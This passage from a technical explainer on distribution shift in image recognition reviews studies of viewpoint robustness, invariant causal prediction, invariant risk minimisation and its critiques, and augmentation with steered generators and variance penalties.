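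The experiments used networks that had not been pretrained and small sets of object categories. They show that ordinary training can teach a network to recognize objects from new angles if the training data is varied enough, but they don't show how much variety a model would need to recognize everyday objects.

### Unstable views in models trained on large collections

Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested nine newer models, including CLIP and two versions of DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. They used 590,400 renderings of household products, taken every 5 degrees around each object, and frames from videos in which people walked around real objects. Each model turns a picture into a list of numbers called *features*. They measured how much these features changed between neighbouring views and classed the 3% of views with the largest changes as unstable.

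They then used an automatic grouping method to divide the unstable views into two types. *Accidental* views hide the object's structure, like the painting seen edge-on. *Out-of-distribution* views show unusual orientations and, in the videos, also include blurred frames. The division is approximate. It matched a human annotator's judgement of which views were accidental 78% of the time on average, and the researchers did not check which views were rare in each model's training data.

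When CLIP chose from a list of written category names, the correct name was among its top five predictions for 69% of stable views of the products, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views. On the video frames, its top prediction was correct for 79% of stable views, 68% of unusual views and 48% of accidental views.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's features and tested it on new objects. The table shows five of the nine models.

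| Model | Products: stable | Products: unusual | Products: accidental | Videos: stable | Videos: unusual | Videos: accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| DeiT III | 91.4% | 73.0% | 63.8% | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

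Unusual views in the videos lowered the nine models' accuracy by 1 to 22 points, and accidental views lowered it by 12 to 30. The models can be compared only roughly, because each has its own set of unstable views. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between models averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues argue that the overlaps differ because geometry alone makes a view accidental, while each model's training data and design affect which other views it recognizes poorly.

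After the extra training, a classifier using CLIP's features reached 63% accuracy on accidental views of the products, though CLIP almost never named them correctly without that training. One possible reason for the improvement is that certain products, such as wall art, account for many of the edge-on views. A classifier could then use that correlation to make the best available guess, that a thin strip is probably a picture, without recovering anything about the object's shape.

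### Moving the camera away from a known view

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) measured how performance changes with the size of the change in viewing angle. The researchers gave seven models reference pictures with the object's outline marked, then new pictures of the same kinds of object from other angles. The models had to mark the object in each new picture by matching small patches of the picture to patches of the reference pictures. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the results depend on how similar a model's features remain as the camera moves.

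The score is the area where the predicted and correct outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect match scores 1. In the easiest setting, the references came from 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the new pictures came from the angles between them. In the hardest setting, all the references came from 0 degrees, and the new pictures came from 15 to 90 degrees.

| Model | Four reference angles | One reference angle | Largest loss in a single 15° step |
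|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 2% |
| DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 3% |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.70 | 3% |
| DINO | 0.78 | 0.69 | 6% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 10% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 6% |
| TIPS | 0.67 | 0.46 | 11% |

The last column gives each loss as a percentage of the model's score at 0 degrees. Scores fell as the camera moved away from the reference view, and they fell most steeply over the first few steps. For most models, the decline was gradual. Zero degrees is the first frame of each video, so the test measures how far a view is from the reference view rather than how unusual that view is. The test also stops at a quarter turn and includes nothing like the overturned school bus.

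Lilova and colleagues suggest that the DINO models do well because their training rewards consistent features for altered versions of the same picture. This explanation is tentative because the models also differ in training data and in the picture sizes they were designed for. The ranking also seems to depend on the task. DINOv2 was among the steadiest models here, but it lost 19 points on unusual views of products in the tests by Michalkiewicz and colleagues. SigLIP lost less than a point on unusual video frames, but its successor, SigLIP2, was one of the two weakest models at marking outlines from a single reference angle. A model needs one summary of the whole picture to name an object and reliable features for every small patch to mark its outline, and it may keep one stable without the other.

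Scores also varied widely between objects. The models did well on broccoli and on durian, a spiky and nearly round fruit, and poorly on coat racks and guitar stands. DINOv3, the best model overall, was among the worst on those two objects when it had a single reference angle. Thin objects are hard to outline from any direction because a small error covers a large share of their area, so the change of angle doesn't fully explain their low scores. The models also scored badly on beds, largely because the dataset outlines they were scored against left out headboards and parts of mattresses.

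## Can an algorithm find stable features by comparing environments?

Researchers who paste birds onto new backgrounds or turn a school bus upside down have already decided which factor to vary. In many applications, nobody knows in advance which features are unreliable, but the data come from several hospitals, cameras or countries. An algorithm could apply the invariance argument to such data by looking for features whose relationship with the target is the same in every environment.

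### Testing every set of variables

*Invariant causal prediction* applies this idea to data with separate variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set, and regress the target Y on it.
2. Test whether the regression is the same in all environments, in both its coefficients and the distribution of its errors.
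3. Return the features that appear in every set that passes the test.

In the earlier chain, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the noise in X₁, Y and X₂ has variance 10, 10 and 1, respectively. A second environment could double the variance of X₁, raise the variance of the noise in X₂ to 5, or do both. With unlimited data, the tests would give these results.

| Features in the regression | Only X₁ changes | Only X₂ changes | Both change |
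|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| X₁ | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| X₂ | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Features returned** | X₁ | None | X₁ |

When only X₁ changes, the regression on both features passes too, but the procedure still returns X₁ alone, even though adding X₂ would be safe and would greatly reduce the error. When only X₂ changes, the distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes and the procedure returns no features.

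If the test wrongly rejects a valid set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability the procedure returns only true causes. This holds because the procedure returns the features common to all passing sets, and whenever the true set of causes passes, those features must lie inside it. The guarantee assumes that no environment changes the equation for Y and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable confounds Y and its causes.

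With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method identifies no causes. Finding all the causes requires varied environments. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on each variable other than Y is enough. For some causal graphs, a single intervention on a suitable cause is enough.

They also applied the method to gene-knockout experiments, in which the activity of one gene varied more after knockouts of other genes than in ordinary cells. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first's activity.

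### Why this fails for pixels

Each extra feature doubles the number of sets to test. Twenty features give about a million sets, and the 196 pixels of a 14 × 14 image give about 10⁵⁹. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance, or first discarding features that get no weight in a regression on the pooled data.

Such shortcuts do not solve the main problem, which is that individual pixels are the wrong variables. The same pixel can show a horn in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed set of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. An algorithm for images would therefore have to construct stable features from pixels as well as select them.

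They also object to the requirement that errors have the same distribution in every environment. If the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the test rejects X₁, even though the best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both.

### Invariant risk minimisation, step by step

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) splits a model into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find features for which the same classifier is best in every environment:

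minimise the sum over environments of error(w applied to Φ), subject to w having the lowest possible error on Φ in each environment.

In the chain, a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies the constraint because the best weight on X₁ is always 1, but one that keeps X₂ does not because the best weights change with the noise. A representation that outputs zero for every input can satisfy it too, so the objective also includes the prediction error.

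This is a two-level problem because the algorithm must find the best classifier for each environment to check a single candidate for Φ. A neural network goes through very many candidates during training, so Arjovsky and colleagues simplified the objective in three steps.

The new objective replaces the constraint with a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. With a finite λ, the model can keep a slightly unstable feature if that feature reduces the error enough. Someone also has to choose λ.

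Arjovsky and colleagues penalise the gradient of the error in each environment, which is how steeply the error changes when w changes slightly. For a linear classifier with a standard loss, the gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal. Penalising the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment works badly. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and c times X₂. The best weight on the second feature is 10/(11c), so as c shrinks towards zero, the penalty grows without limit just as the model is about to drop X₂. Even with the gradient penalty, the overall problem can have several local solutions, so the result may depend on where training starts.

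**The method fixes the classifier at w = 1.** If w could vary, the model could shrink the features and increase w by the same factor, which would reduce the penalty without changing the predictions. Fixing w prevents this, and Φ can make any adjustment w would have made. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough for linear classifiers, so Φ becomes the whole predictor. However, the penalty then tests only whether multiplying all the predictions by one factor would reduce the error, and ignores more complicated corrections.

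The practical version, called IRMv1, minimises

sum over environments of [error(Φ) + λ × (slope of the error in w at w = 1)²].

If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction f and the target Y, the slope is the average of f × (f − Y). For the rule "predict X₁", the slope is zero in every environment of the chain. A least-squares rule on both features, fitted where the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10, also has zero slope in that environment. Its slope is about −0.83 where both variances are 20, so IRMv1 penalises it.

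### The coloured digits

Colored MNIST tests whether IRMv1 can do this with images. It uses the coloured digits described earlier, each red or green, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit predicts the final label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment.

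| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect digit rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The network with ordinary training relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. Colour alone would give 85% accuracy on new pictures from the two training environments, and adding the digit's shape cannot improve on that. The network's training accuracy of 87.4% therefore implies that it also memorised some labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower in training but about 50 points higher in the test, where it came within about 6 points of the greyscale model, which could not use colour.

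The design of the experiment favours IRM in several ways:

- **Known environments.** The algorithm knows which environment each picture came from. As the example with two interchangeable features showed, merged data cannot identify the stable one.
- **A single colour cue.** There is one unstable feature with two values, and its link to the label differs clearly between the two environments. Photographs contain many unstable features, and their links to the label may vary together.
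- **A reversal at test time.** A perfect digit rule is better than a perfect colour rule only if colour predicts the label less than 75% of the time. If the test had resembled either training environment, ordinary training would have won.

How researchers chose the settings also matters. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. A user with no data from the new environment could not pick a network this way. Arjovsky and colleagues also did not tune ordinary training this way.

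When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with a squared-error loss and many random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training on the test. But the IRMv1 network that scored best on the training objective did notably worse on the test than a model that always outputs zero. The experiment shows that the penalty can lead a network to ignore colour, but it doesn't show that the right settings can be found from training data alone.

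*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduces *risk extrapolation* (REx), which adds a penalty on the variance of the errors across environments. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes this penalty as the practical form of REx. In Colored MNIST, a colour rule is wrong for 20% of the pictures in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a digit rule is wrong for 25% in both, so a large enough penalty favours the digit. Another version minimises the worst weighted sum of the errors, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. With weights of 2 and −1, the colour rule scores 2 × 20% − 10% = 30%, as if the trend between the environments continued for one more step, while the digit rule scores 25%. REx can also help when only the mix of inputs changes, which IRM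 does not address. But REx cannot distinguish an unstable rule from a stable one whose errors differ because one environment is harder to predict. In the chain with noise of variance 10 and 20, the causal rule's errors are 10 and 20, so REx penalises it, although IRM does not.

### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a simple model of classification. Each example has stable features, whose relationship with the label never changes, and environmental features, whose average for each label differs between environments. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the algorithm receives a mixture of them. With a linear mixture, the ideal IRM objective selects the best stable rule if there are more environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments,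 or an equal number, some rule that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it instead.

An invented example with two environments and two environmental features shows why. In one country, cow pictures average 2 for green ground and 1 for bright sky. In the other, they average 1 and 2. The averages for camel pictures are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same everywhere. Each feature's average differs between the countries, but the sum of the two features averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. The best classifier based on the sum is the same in both countries, so it meets IRM's criterion. In a third country where cow pictures average −2 and −1, the same classifier labels most cows as camels.

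Colored MNIST has two environments and one colour cue, so it meets this condition. A collection of photographs may have many more environmental features than sites. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved that linear IRM works with enough environments, and that the number needed grows with the number of features, but they noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Later tests partly support the count. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, including three of the researchers who introduced IRM, built small linear problems with three environments, five stable features and five unstable ones. They chose each model's settings using only data from the training environments, then tested the model with the unstable features shuffled.

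On a regression problem like the chain, IRMv1 performed almost as well as a model trained with shuffled unstable features, and adding more unstable features did not make it worse. On a problem that imitates cows and camels, its error rate was 42% to 50% across the environments, compared with 40% to 47% for ordinary training and 0% for the model trained with shuffled features. The animal features in this problem are a hundredth the size of the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them. In another problem, IRMv1 approached the best possible result once it had about six environments, one more than the number of unstable features. The number of environments therefore matters for some problems, but IRMv1 can fail even with enough of them and sometimes succeed with too few.

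### Rules that look stable only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a rule that uses only the stable features in the region near the training environments and gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Very few training examples fall outside that region, so the IRM penalty on this rule is tiny. With many environmental features, telling it apart from the truly stable rule would take an exponentially large number of examples.

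In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the familiar region, and the rule predicts like an ordinarily trained model. If the correlations between the environmental features and the label also reverse strongly enough, the rule can be wrong about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend this result to REx and similar methods, and conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting.

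The theorem shows that such a rule exists and that the penalty barely affects it, but not that a network would learn it. Kamath and colleagues note that the example relies on environments that hardly overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. In Colored MNIST, every environment contains both red and green pictures of every digit, so the test has no unfamiliar region where the rule could start to behave differently. The result is more worrying for a camera site whose scenery looks unlike anything in training.

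### The gap between the ideal and the practical objective

Adding more environments would not fix the failure that Kamath and colleagues found. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour, with all values coded as −1 or 1. In their main example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test. The table gives each rule's loss, which is half the average squared difference between its output and the label. "Practical IRM" means the objective with w fixed at 1 and a zero slope required in every environment.

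| Environment | Ordinary training | Ideal IRM | Practical IRM | Always output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Colour agrees 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Colour agrees 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Ideal IRM uses only the shape. Practical IRM depends on colour even more than ordinary training does, and has a higher test loss. It outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to "yes", and 0.29 when only the shape does. If the outputs were converted to yes-or-no answers, the first three rules in the table would all follow the shape, so they would be equally accurate, though they differ in confidence.

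The penalty is based on the average of f × (f − Y), which for the practical rule is zero in both training environments and in the test. Yet when the rule outputs 0.29, the average label is about 0.38 in the first training environment, 0.50 in the second and 0.98 in the test. The rule would fail the ideal objective because the same output corresponds to a different average label in each environment. The practical version checks only one average over all the outputs, where errors in opposite directions cancel out.

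Adding more environments of this type does not remove the practical rule, because the rule passes in every one. IRMv1 still selects it over the shape rule if colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in every environment. Increasing λ makes the problem worse, because it moves the solution away from the ordinary rule and towards the practical rule.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same percentages. IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. The experiment therefore did not reproduce IRMv1's full disadvantage, but IRMv1 no longer had the clear lead it had on the original version.

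Finite data cause another problem, because in a small sample even a stable link varies slightly from one environment to the next. Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages in a solvable example by half a point or less, and found that the only rule that satisfied the practical constraint exactly was to output zero for every input. A finite λ can tolerate such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose its value.

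Even IRM's ideal objective can select the wrong rule when several are stable. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features that each have a fixed relationship with the label. One predicts slightly better in all the training environments but worse in some others. IRM selects that feature because it compares stable rules by training error.

### Repairing the penalty

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, accept this criticism and attribute the problem to the form of the penalty. For a squared loss, IRMv1 requires the average of f × Y to equal the average of f² within each environment. Both averages can change between environments, so the condition does not force anything to stay the same.

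Their alternative, MRI, requires examples with the same label to have the same average output in every environment, whereas IRM requires examples with the same output to have the same average label. In its practical form, MRI requires the average of f × Y, the output times the label, to be equal in all environments. In the earlier two-feature example, with an output of a × shape + b × colour, this average is 0.8a + 0.6b in one training environment and 0.8a + 0.5b in the other. These are equal only if b is zero, so the condition excludes colour completely.

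Huh and Baidya prove that in linear problems MRI removes all the unstable features if there are more environments than unstable features and the links between those features and the label vary in enough different ways across environments. MRI therefore avoids the flaw that Kamath and colleagues found in IRM, but its guarantee still requires as many environments as IRM's.

They tested both methods with the usual fixed penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that adjusts how strongly each constraint is enforced during training. The table shows test accuracy on Colored MNIST and on artificial images in which a coarse pattern is stable but a fine texture is not.

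| Method | Colored MNIST | Pattern and texture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 50% |
| IRMv1, fixed penalty | 23% | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 77% |
| MRI, fixed penalty | 63% | 85% |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 86% |
| Ordinary training without the unstable link | 74% | 86% |

With the fixed penalty, IRMv1 often gave the same output for every picture. On Colored MNIST, the better optimisation technique accounts for almost all of the improvement, and IRMv1 then matches MRI in accuracy. On the patterns, MRI is still clearly better. Huh and Baidya add that accuracy can hide differences between the methods, because colour may still affect a model's output without changing its answer. On Colored MNIST, MRI had a lower loss than IRMv1, at 0.64 against 0.69.

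MRI assumes that the label proportions and the distribution of the stable features are the same in every environment. If one clinic sees twice as many cancers as another, the average of f × Y can differ even for a model that uses only stable features. Both methods also need environments that overlap substantially. Huh and Baidya report no significant gain over ordinary training on two collections of natural photographs.

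### When are the data and computation feasible?

Even if an objective has the right solution, there may be no practical way to find it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) showed that this can happen even when the data contain enough information to identify the stable features.

The hardness argument starts from *sparse recovery*, the task of finding a few relevant features hidden among many. It assumes that no fast algorithm can solve some version of this task, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The construction adds one unstable feature, whose link to the label differs between environments, to the data from such a task. An exhaustive search can then find the stable combination of features from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm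 that came close to finding this combination would also solve the sparse recovery task, which contradicts the assumption. The construction needs only two environments.

Zhou and colleagues describe the result as conditional and worst-case, and they do not claim that the assumption follows from established hardness results. The unstable feature is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes across environments. Finding the stable signal among the remaining features is hard, and it would be just as hard with a single environment and no spurious feature to remove. The theorem is therefore more a limit on finding predictive features in general than on telling stable ones from unstable ones.

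They also identify cases where efficient methods can work, such as when changes in simple correlations show which features are unstable. They place Colored MNIST roughly in this category. Subtle shifts that involve many features at once are less likely to belong there.

Their analysis of sample size has more direct practical use. Let d be the number of features, k the number of stable dimensions, E the number of environments and γ the amount by which the unstable features' links to the label differ between environments. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

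k(d − k) / (E × γ²).

Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the data needed, and doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. The environments must also differ in enough directions. The condition that guarantees this requires more environments than unstable dimensions, the same count that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

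In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them stable, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the algorithm found from 20%, the same as random selection, to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised the share from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before attributing poor results to the algorithm. If it varies little, more varied environments will usually help more than extra examples from similar ones.

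They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST that must contain less label noise than the original, because greyscale models scored up to 93%. With 500 training pictures, IRM scored 72% in the new environment and ordinary training scored 69%. With 2,000 pictures, the scores were 91% and 90%. In another test, colour and label were equally strongly linked in all the training environments, so comparing them could not reveal that colour was unreliable. IRM still had a worst-group accuracy of 61%, against 54% for ordinary training. At least some of that advantage must have come from something other than finding stable features, such as a general effect of the penalty on how closely the network fits its training data.

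## Can altered training images remove the dependence on background and viewpoint?

Methods that compare environments can use only the variation in the data. Developers who already know that backgrounds or camera angles cause problems can create more variation by altering the training images.

Suppose 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. If someone replaces each animal's background with grass or sand by coin toss, about half of each kind end up on grass. The background then no longer predicts the label, so ordinary training can't lower its error by using it. The coin toss is an intervention on the background, and the same reasoning applies to the camera angle.

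Developers usually keep the original pictures too, so part of the link remains. With four altered copies of every original, 58% of the cows in the enlarged set still stand on grass. Altered pictures can also help against a diversity shift, but only if they show backgrounds or angles that the originals lack.

### Why more samples from a generator are not enough

An image generator trained on the same photographs can produce any number of new cow pictures, but about nine in ten will show the cow on grass, because the generator is trained to match the originals. Mao and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each digit had two typical background colours in the training set, but not in the test set. They trained a generator on the training pictures, then trained one classifier on ordinary samples from it and another on *steered* samples. To steer the generator, they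 randomly shifted its internal numbers along two main directions of variation, which produced background colours that the training set did not contain.

| Training method | Accuracy, familiar colours | Accuracy, changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 99.5% | 8.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 87.3% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary samples from the generator | 59.9% | 11.3% |
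| Steered samples from the generator | 58.5% | 29.6% |

Steering made a large difference, but 29.6% is still poor for reading digits, where random guessing scores 10%. The generator's pictures are probably part of the problem, since training on its ordinary samples lowered accuracy by 40 points even on familiar colours.

### Steering a generator of photographs

For photographs, Mao and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. Developers train such a network alongside a second one that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. BigGAN turns a class name and a list of random numbers into a picture. Shifting its internal features along certain directions has much the same visual effect in every class. In the examples that Mao and colleagues show, one direction rotates the object, another changes its size and a third changes the background. Their procedure has three steps:

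1. Pick a class and a random starting picture.
2. Pick one of the 60 main directions and a random step size, in the same way for every class.
3. Shift the features by that step and generate the new picture, keeping the class fixed.

Steering shifts a generated picture independently of its label, but the starting picture still depends on the label. A picture of a ladle may start with the ladle in someone's hand, and a small shift can leave the hand there. Steering therefore weakens the link between label and background without necessarily removing it.

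The classifier's training objective has three parts:

error on original photographs + λ₁ × error on steered pictures + λ₂ × error on restyled photographs.

Mao and colleagues first tried to steer each real photograph directly by finding the generator inputs that would reproduce it, but the reproductions were not accurate enough. They instead made the restyled photographs with style transfer, which gave real photographs the colours and textures of the steered pictures. This mostly changes the background and does not rotate the object.

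Mao and colleagues also used steering to train the network that produced the nuisance estimates discussed earlier, using generated pictures shifted by known amounts along 55 directions. Those estimates predicted ImageNet labels up to eight times as accurately as chance, which would be 8% with 100 classes but only 0.8% with 1,000. The link between estimates and labels stayed strong in ordinary samples from the generator but largely disappeared in the steered pictures. That check is partly circular, because it measures variation along the same directions that the method had randomised.

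ObjectNet is a more independent test because its rooms and angles were randomly assigned. The table shows ResNet-152's accuracy with two levels of conventional augmentation.

| Training pictures | Random crops and flips | With rotation and colour changes as well |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| With ordinary generated samples | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| With steered pictures | 34.47% | 39.21% |
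| With steered pictures and restyled photographs | 34.69% | 39.38% |

Mao and colleagues describe the final 39.38% as a gain of more than 9 points over the published benchmark of 30%. Most of that gain comes from the conventional rotation and colour changes, and their own method adds about 2 points. That 2-point comparison is itself uneven, because every network except the baseline was trained for 40 extra passes through the data. Compared with ordinary generated samples, which had the same extra training, the full method gained 1.5 points in one column and 3.0 in the other, so steering seems to help, but only slightly.

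Steered pictures raised the ObjectNet accuracy of the smaller ResNet-18, trained with the stronger conventional augmentation, from 24.42% to 25.71%. Restyled photographs alone raised it to 27.02%, and using both gave 27.03%. Since restyling does not rotate objects, new viewpoints probably contributed little to this gain.

Mao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on generated pictures alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was 45.1% with steered pictures and between 39.1% and 42.7% with ordinary samples, depending on how varied the samples were. ResNet-18, a smaller network, reached 68.8% when trained on real photographs, so the generated pictures could not replace real ones.

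### How informative is the causal bound?

Mao and colleagues support their method with a theorem. Let P(y | do(x)) be the probability of label y when someone sets the image to x, as opposed to coming across x in the data. Even with hidden confounding, this quantity has limits:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

With a steering strategy z, the probabilities in the limits become P(x, y | z) and P(x | z). The gap between the limits is 1 − P(x | z), so the best strategy under the theorem is the one that makes the real images most probable.

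Any single image has a probability close to zero, so the range of possible causal probabilities for each label is nearly as wide as it can be. Suppose a photograph has a probability of one in a million, which is far higher than the true figure, and 90% of its occurrences carry the label "cow" and 10% "camel". The causal probability of "cow" then lies between 0.0000009 and 0.9999999, and that of "camel" between 0.0000001 and 0.9999991. A strategy that makes the photograph ten times as probable narrows each range by only nine millionths.

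Mao and colleagues hope that tighter limits will separate the ranges for different labels. But the formula implies that two ranges can separate only if P(x | z) is above one half, meaning that a single image makes up more than half of the data. The bound is valid, but a classifier cannot use it to choose a label.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the steered factors are independent of the label given the image. In Mao and colleagues' graph, other nuisance factors may still depend on the confounder. Those factors and the steered ones both affect the image, so conditioning on the image can open a path from the steered factors to the label. The limits still hold, but contrary to the theorem, a narrower range need not lie inside the wider one.

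In practice, Mao and colleagues replaced P(x | z) with a score, computed using a pretrained network, for how closely the generated pictures resembled ImageNet's validation photographs. Stronger steering raised both this score and the classifier's accuracy. That is a reason to generate varied and realistic pictures, but it does not test the bound.

### Averaging over other pictures' backgrounds

A later method leaves the pictures alone and varies the background information inside the classifier. Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, estimate the causal effect with this formula:

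P(y | do(x)) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | r, x′) × P(x′).

Here r is a pretrained network's summary of the picture x, and x′ is another picture from the training set. The formula has the same form as the *front-door criterion*, which estimates a causal effect despite a hidden confounder by measuring an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect. The researchers note that r is not a true intermediate variable, so the resemblance is only partial.

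The classifier receives a summary of one picture and small patches from a second. The patches show colours and textures but not the overall shape of the object. In training, both pictures have the same label. At test time, the classifier combines the new picture's summary with patches from 256 random training pictures and averages the predictions. The classifier is meant to learn to take background information from the patches, so that averaging over random patches cancels out its effect.

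The formula gives the causal effect under three assumptions:

- **Separable features.** The picture divides into the features that annotators use and lower-level content such as patches of colour. Hidden factors may link the lower-level content to the label, but they affect the annotators' features only through it.
- **A complete summary.** The summary keeps all the features that annotators use.
- **Divided roles.** The classifier takes only those features from the summary and everything else from the patches.

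The last assumption is doubtful, because a pretrained network's summary also contains the background. The researchers argue that the classifier gains nothing from using the background twice. But in their algorithm, the patches come from a different picture of the same class, so the background in the summary still provides extra evidence about the label.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training and 77.9% with the full method, which did not use group labels. The same network reached 71.6% with a single set of patches and no averaging, so about three quarters of the gain came from the network's design and training. Averaging mattered more in a test on sketches. With one set of pretrained features, the full method reached 29.5% accuracy, but without averaging it reached only 24.9%, below the 27.4% from ordinary training. The sketch figures are somewhat optimistic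 because Mao and colleagues report each method's best test score. On ImageNet-9 pictures with deliberately misleading backgrounds, the gains were 0.4 to 3.4 points, and accuracy stayed below 30%.

### Penalising different answers for the same object

Altered pictures can be used in another way, which is to require the model to give the same answer to two pictures of the same object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group training pictures that share both a label and an identity, such as photographs of one person wearing glasses. Their method minimises

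average error + λ × average variance of the model's output within each group.

If the model's scores for two photographs of the same person are 3 and 1, the variance is 1 and a penalty applies. If the photographs show different people, there is no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using anything that changes between pictures of one object, such as lighting or posture, but still allows it to use differences between objects.

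One theorem shows that if the nuisance factors affect the pixels linearly and can shift without limit, ordinary logistic regression has an infinite worst-case error. With a large enough penalty and enough grouped examples, the worst-case error approaches the lowest achievable value. A second theorem shows that for small shifts, the worst-case error is approximately the ordinary error plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the error within groups, where ξ is the size of the shift. As in anchor regression, the strength of the penalty sets the size of shift the model is protected against.

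In one experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a model to detect glasses in portraits of celebrities. They lowered the image quality of the training pictures with glasses, then reversed this link between quality and glasses in a second test by lowering the quality of the pictures without glasses instead. Ordinary training had an error rate of 2% when the link held and 65% when it was reversed. Grouping different photographs of the same person changed these rates to 13% and 28%. Grouping each picture with a copy of itself at a slightly different quality reduced the error rate after the reversal to 13%.

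Adding the same copies to the training set without the penalty made no noticeable difference. All the copies were low-quality pictures of people with glasses, so the link between glasses and low quality was as strong as before. The penalty worked because it used the difference within each pair, so the altered pictures did not need to balance the dataset.

In another experiment, researchers trained a network to tell elephants from horses after adding 250 greyscale copies of elephant pictures to the training data. With ordinary training, the error rate rose from 24% on natural test pictures to about 52% when the horses were turned grey and the elephants reddish brown. With the penalty, the error rate was 30% on both sets. The model that ignored colour did worse on natural pictures because colour helps to tell the animals apart there.

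### Training on many views of each object

Requiring similar outputs for different views of an object also reduces dependence on viewpoint. Earlier methods searched for the most misleading views of each object and trained on those, which takes a lot of computation. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) estimate that one such method needs about 400 hours of GPU time to train a ResNet-50 on only 1,000 objects.

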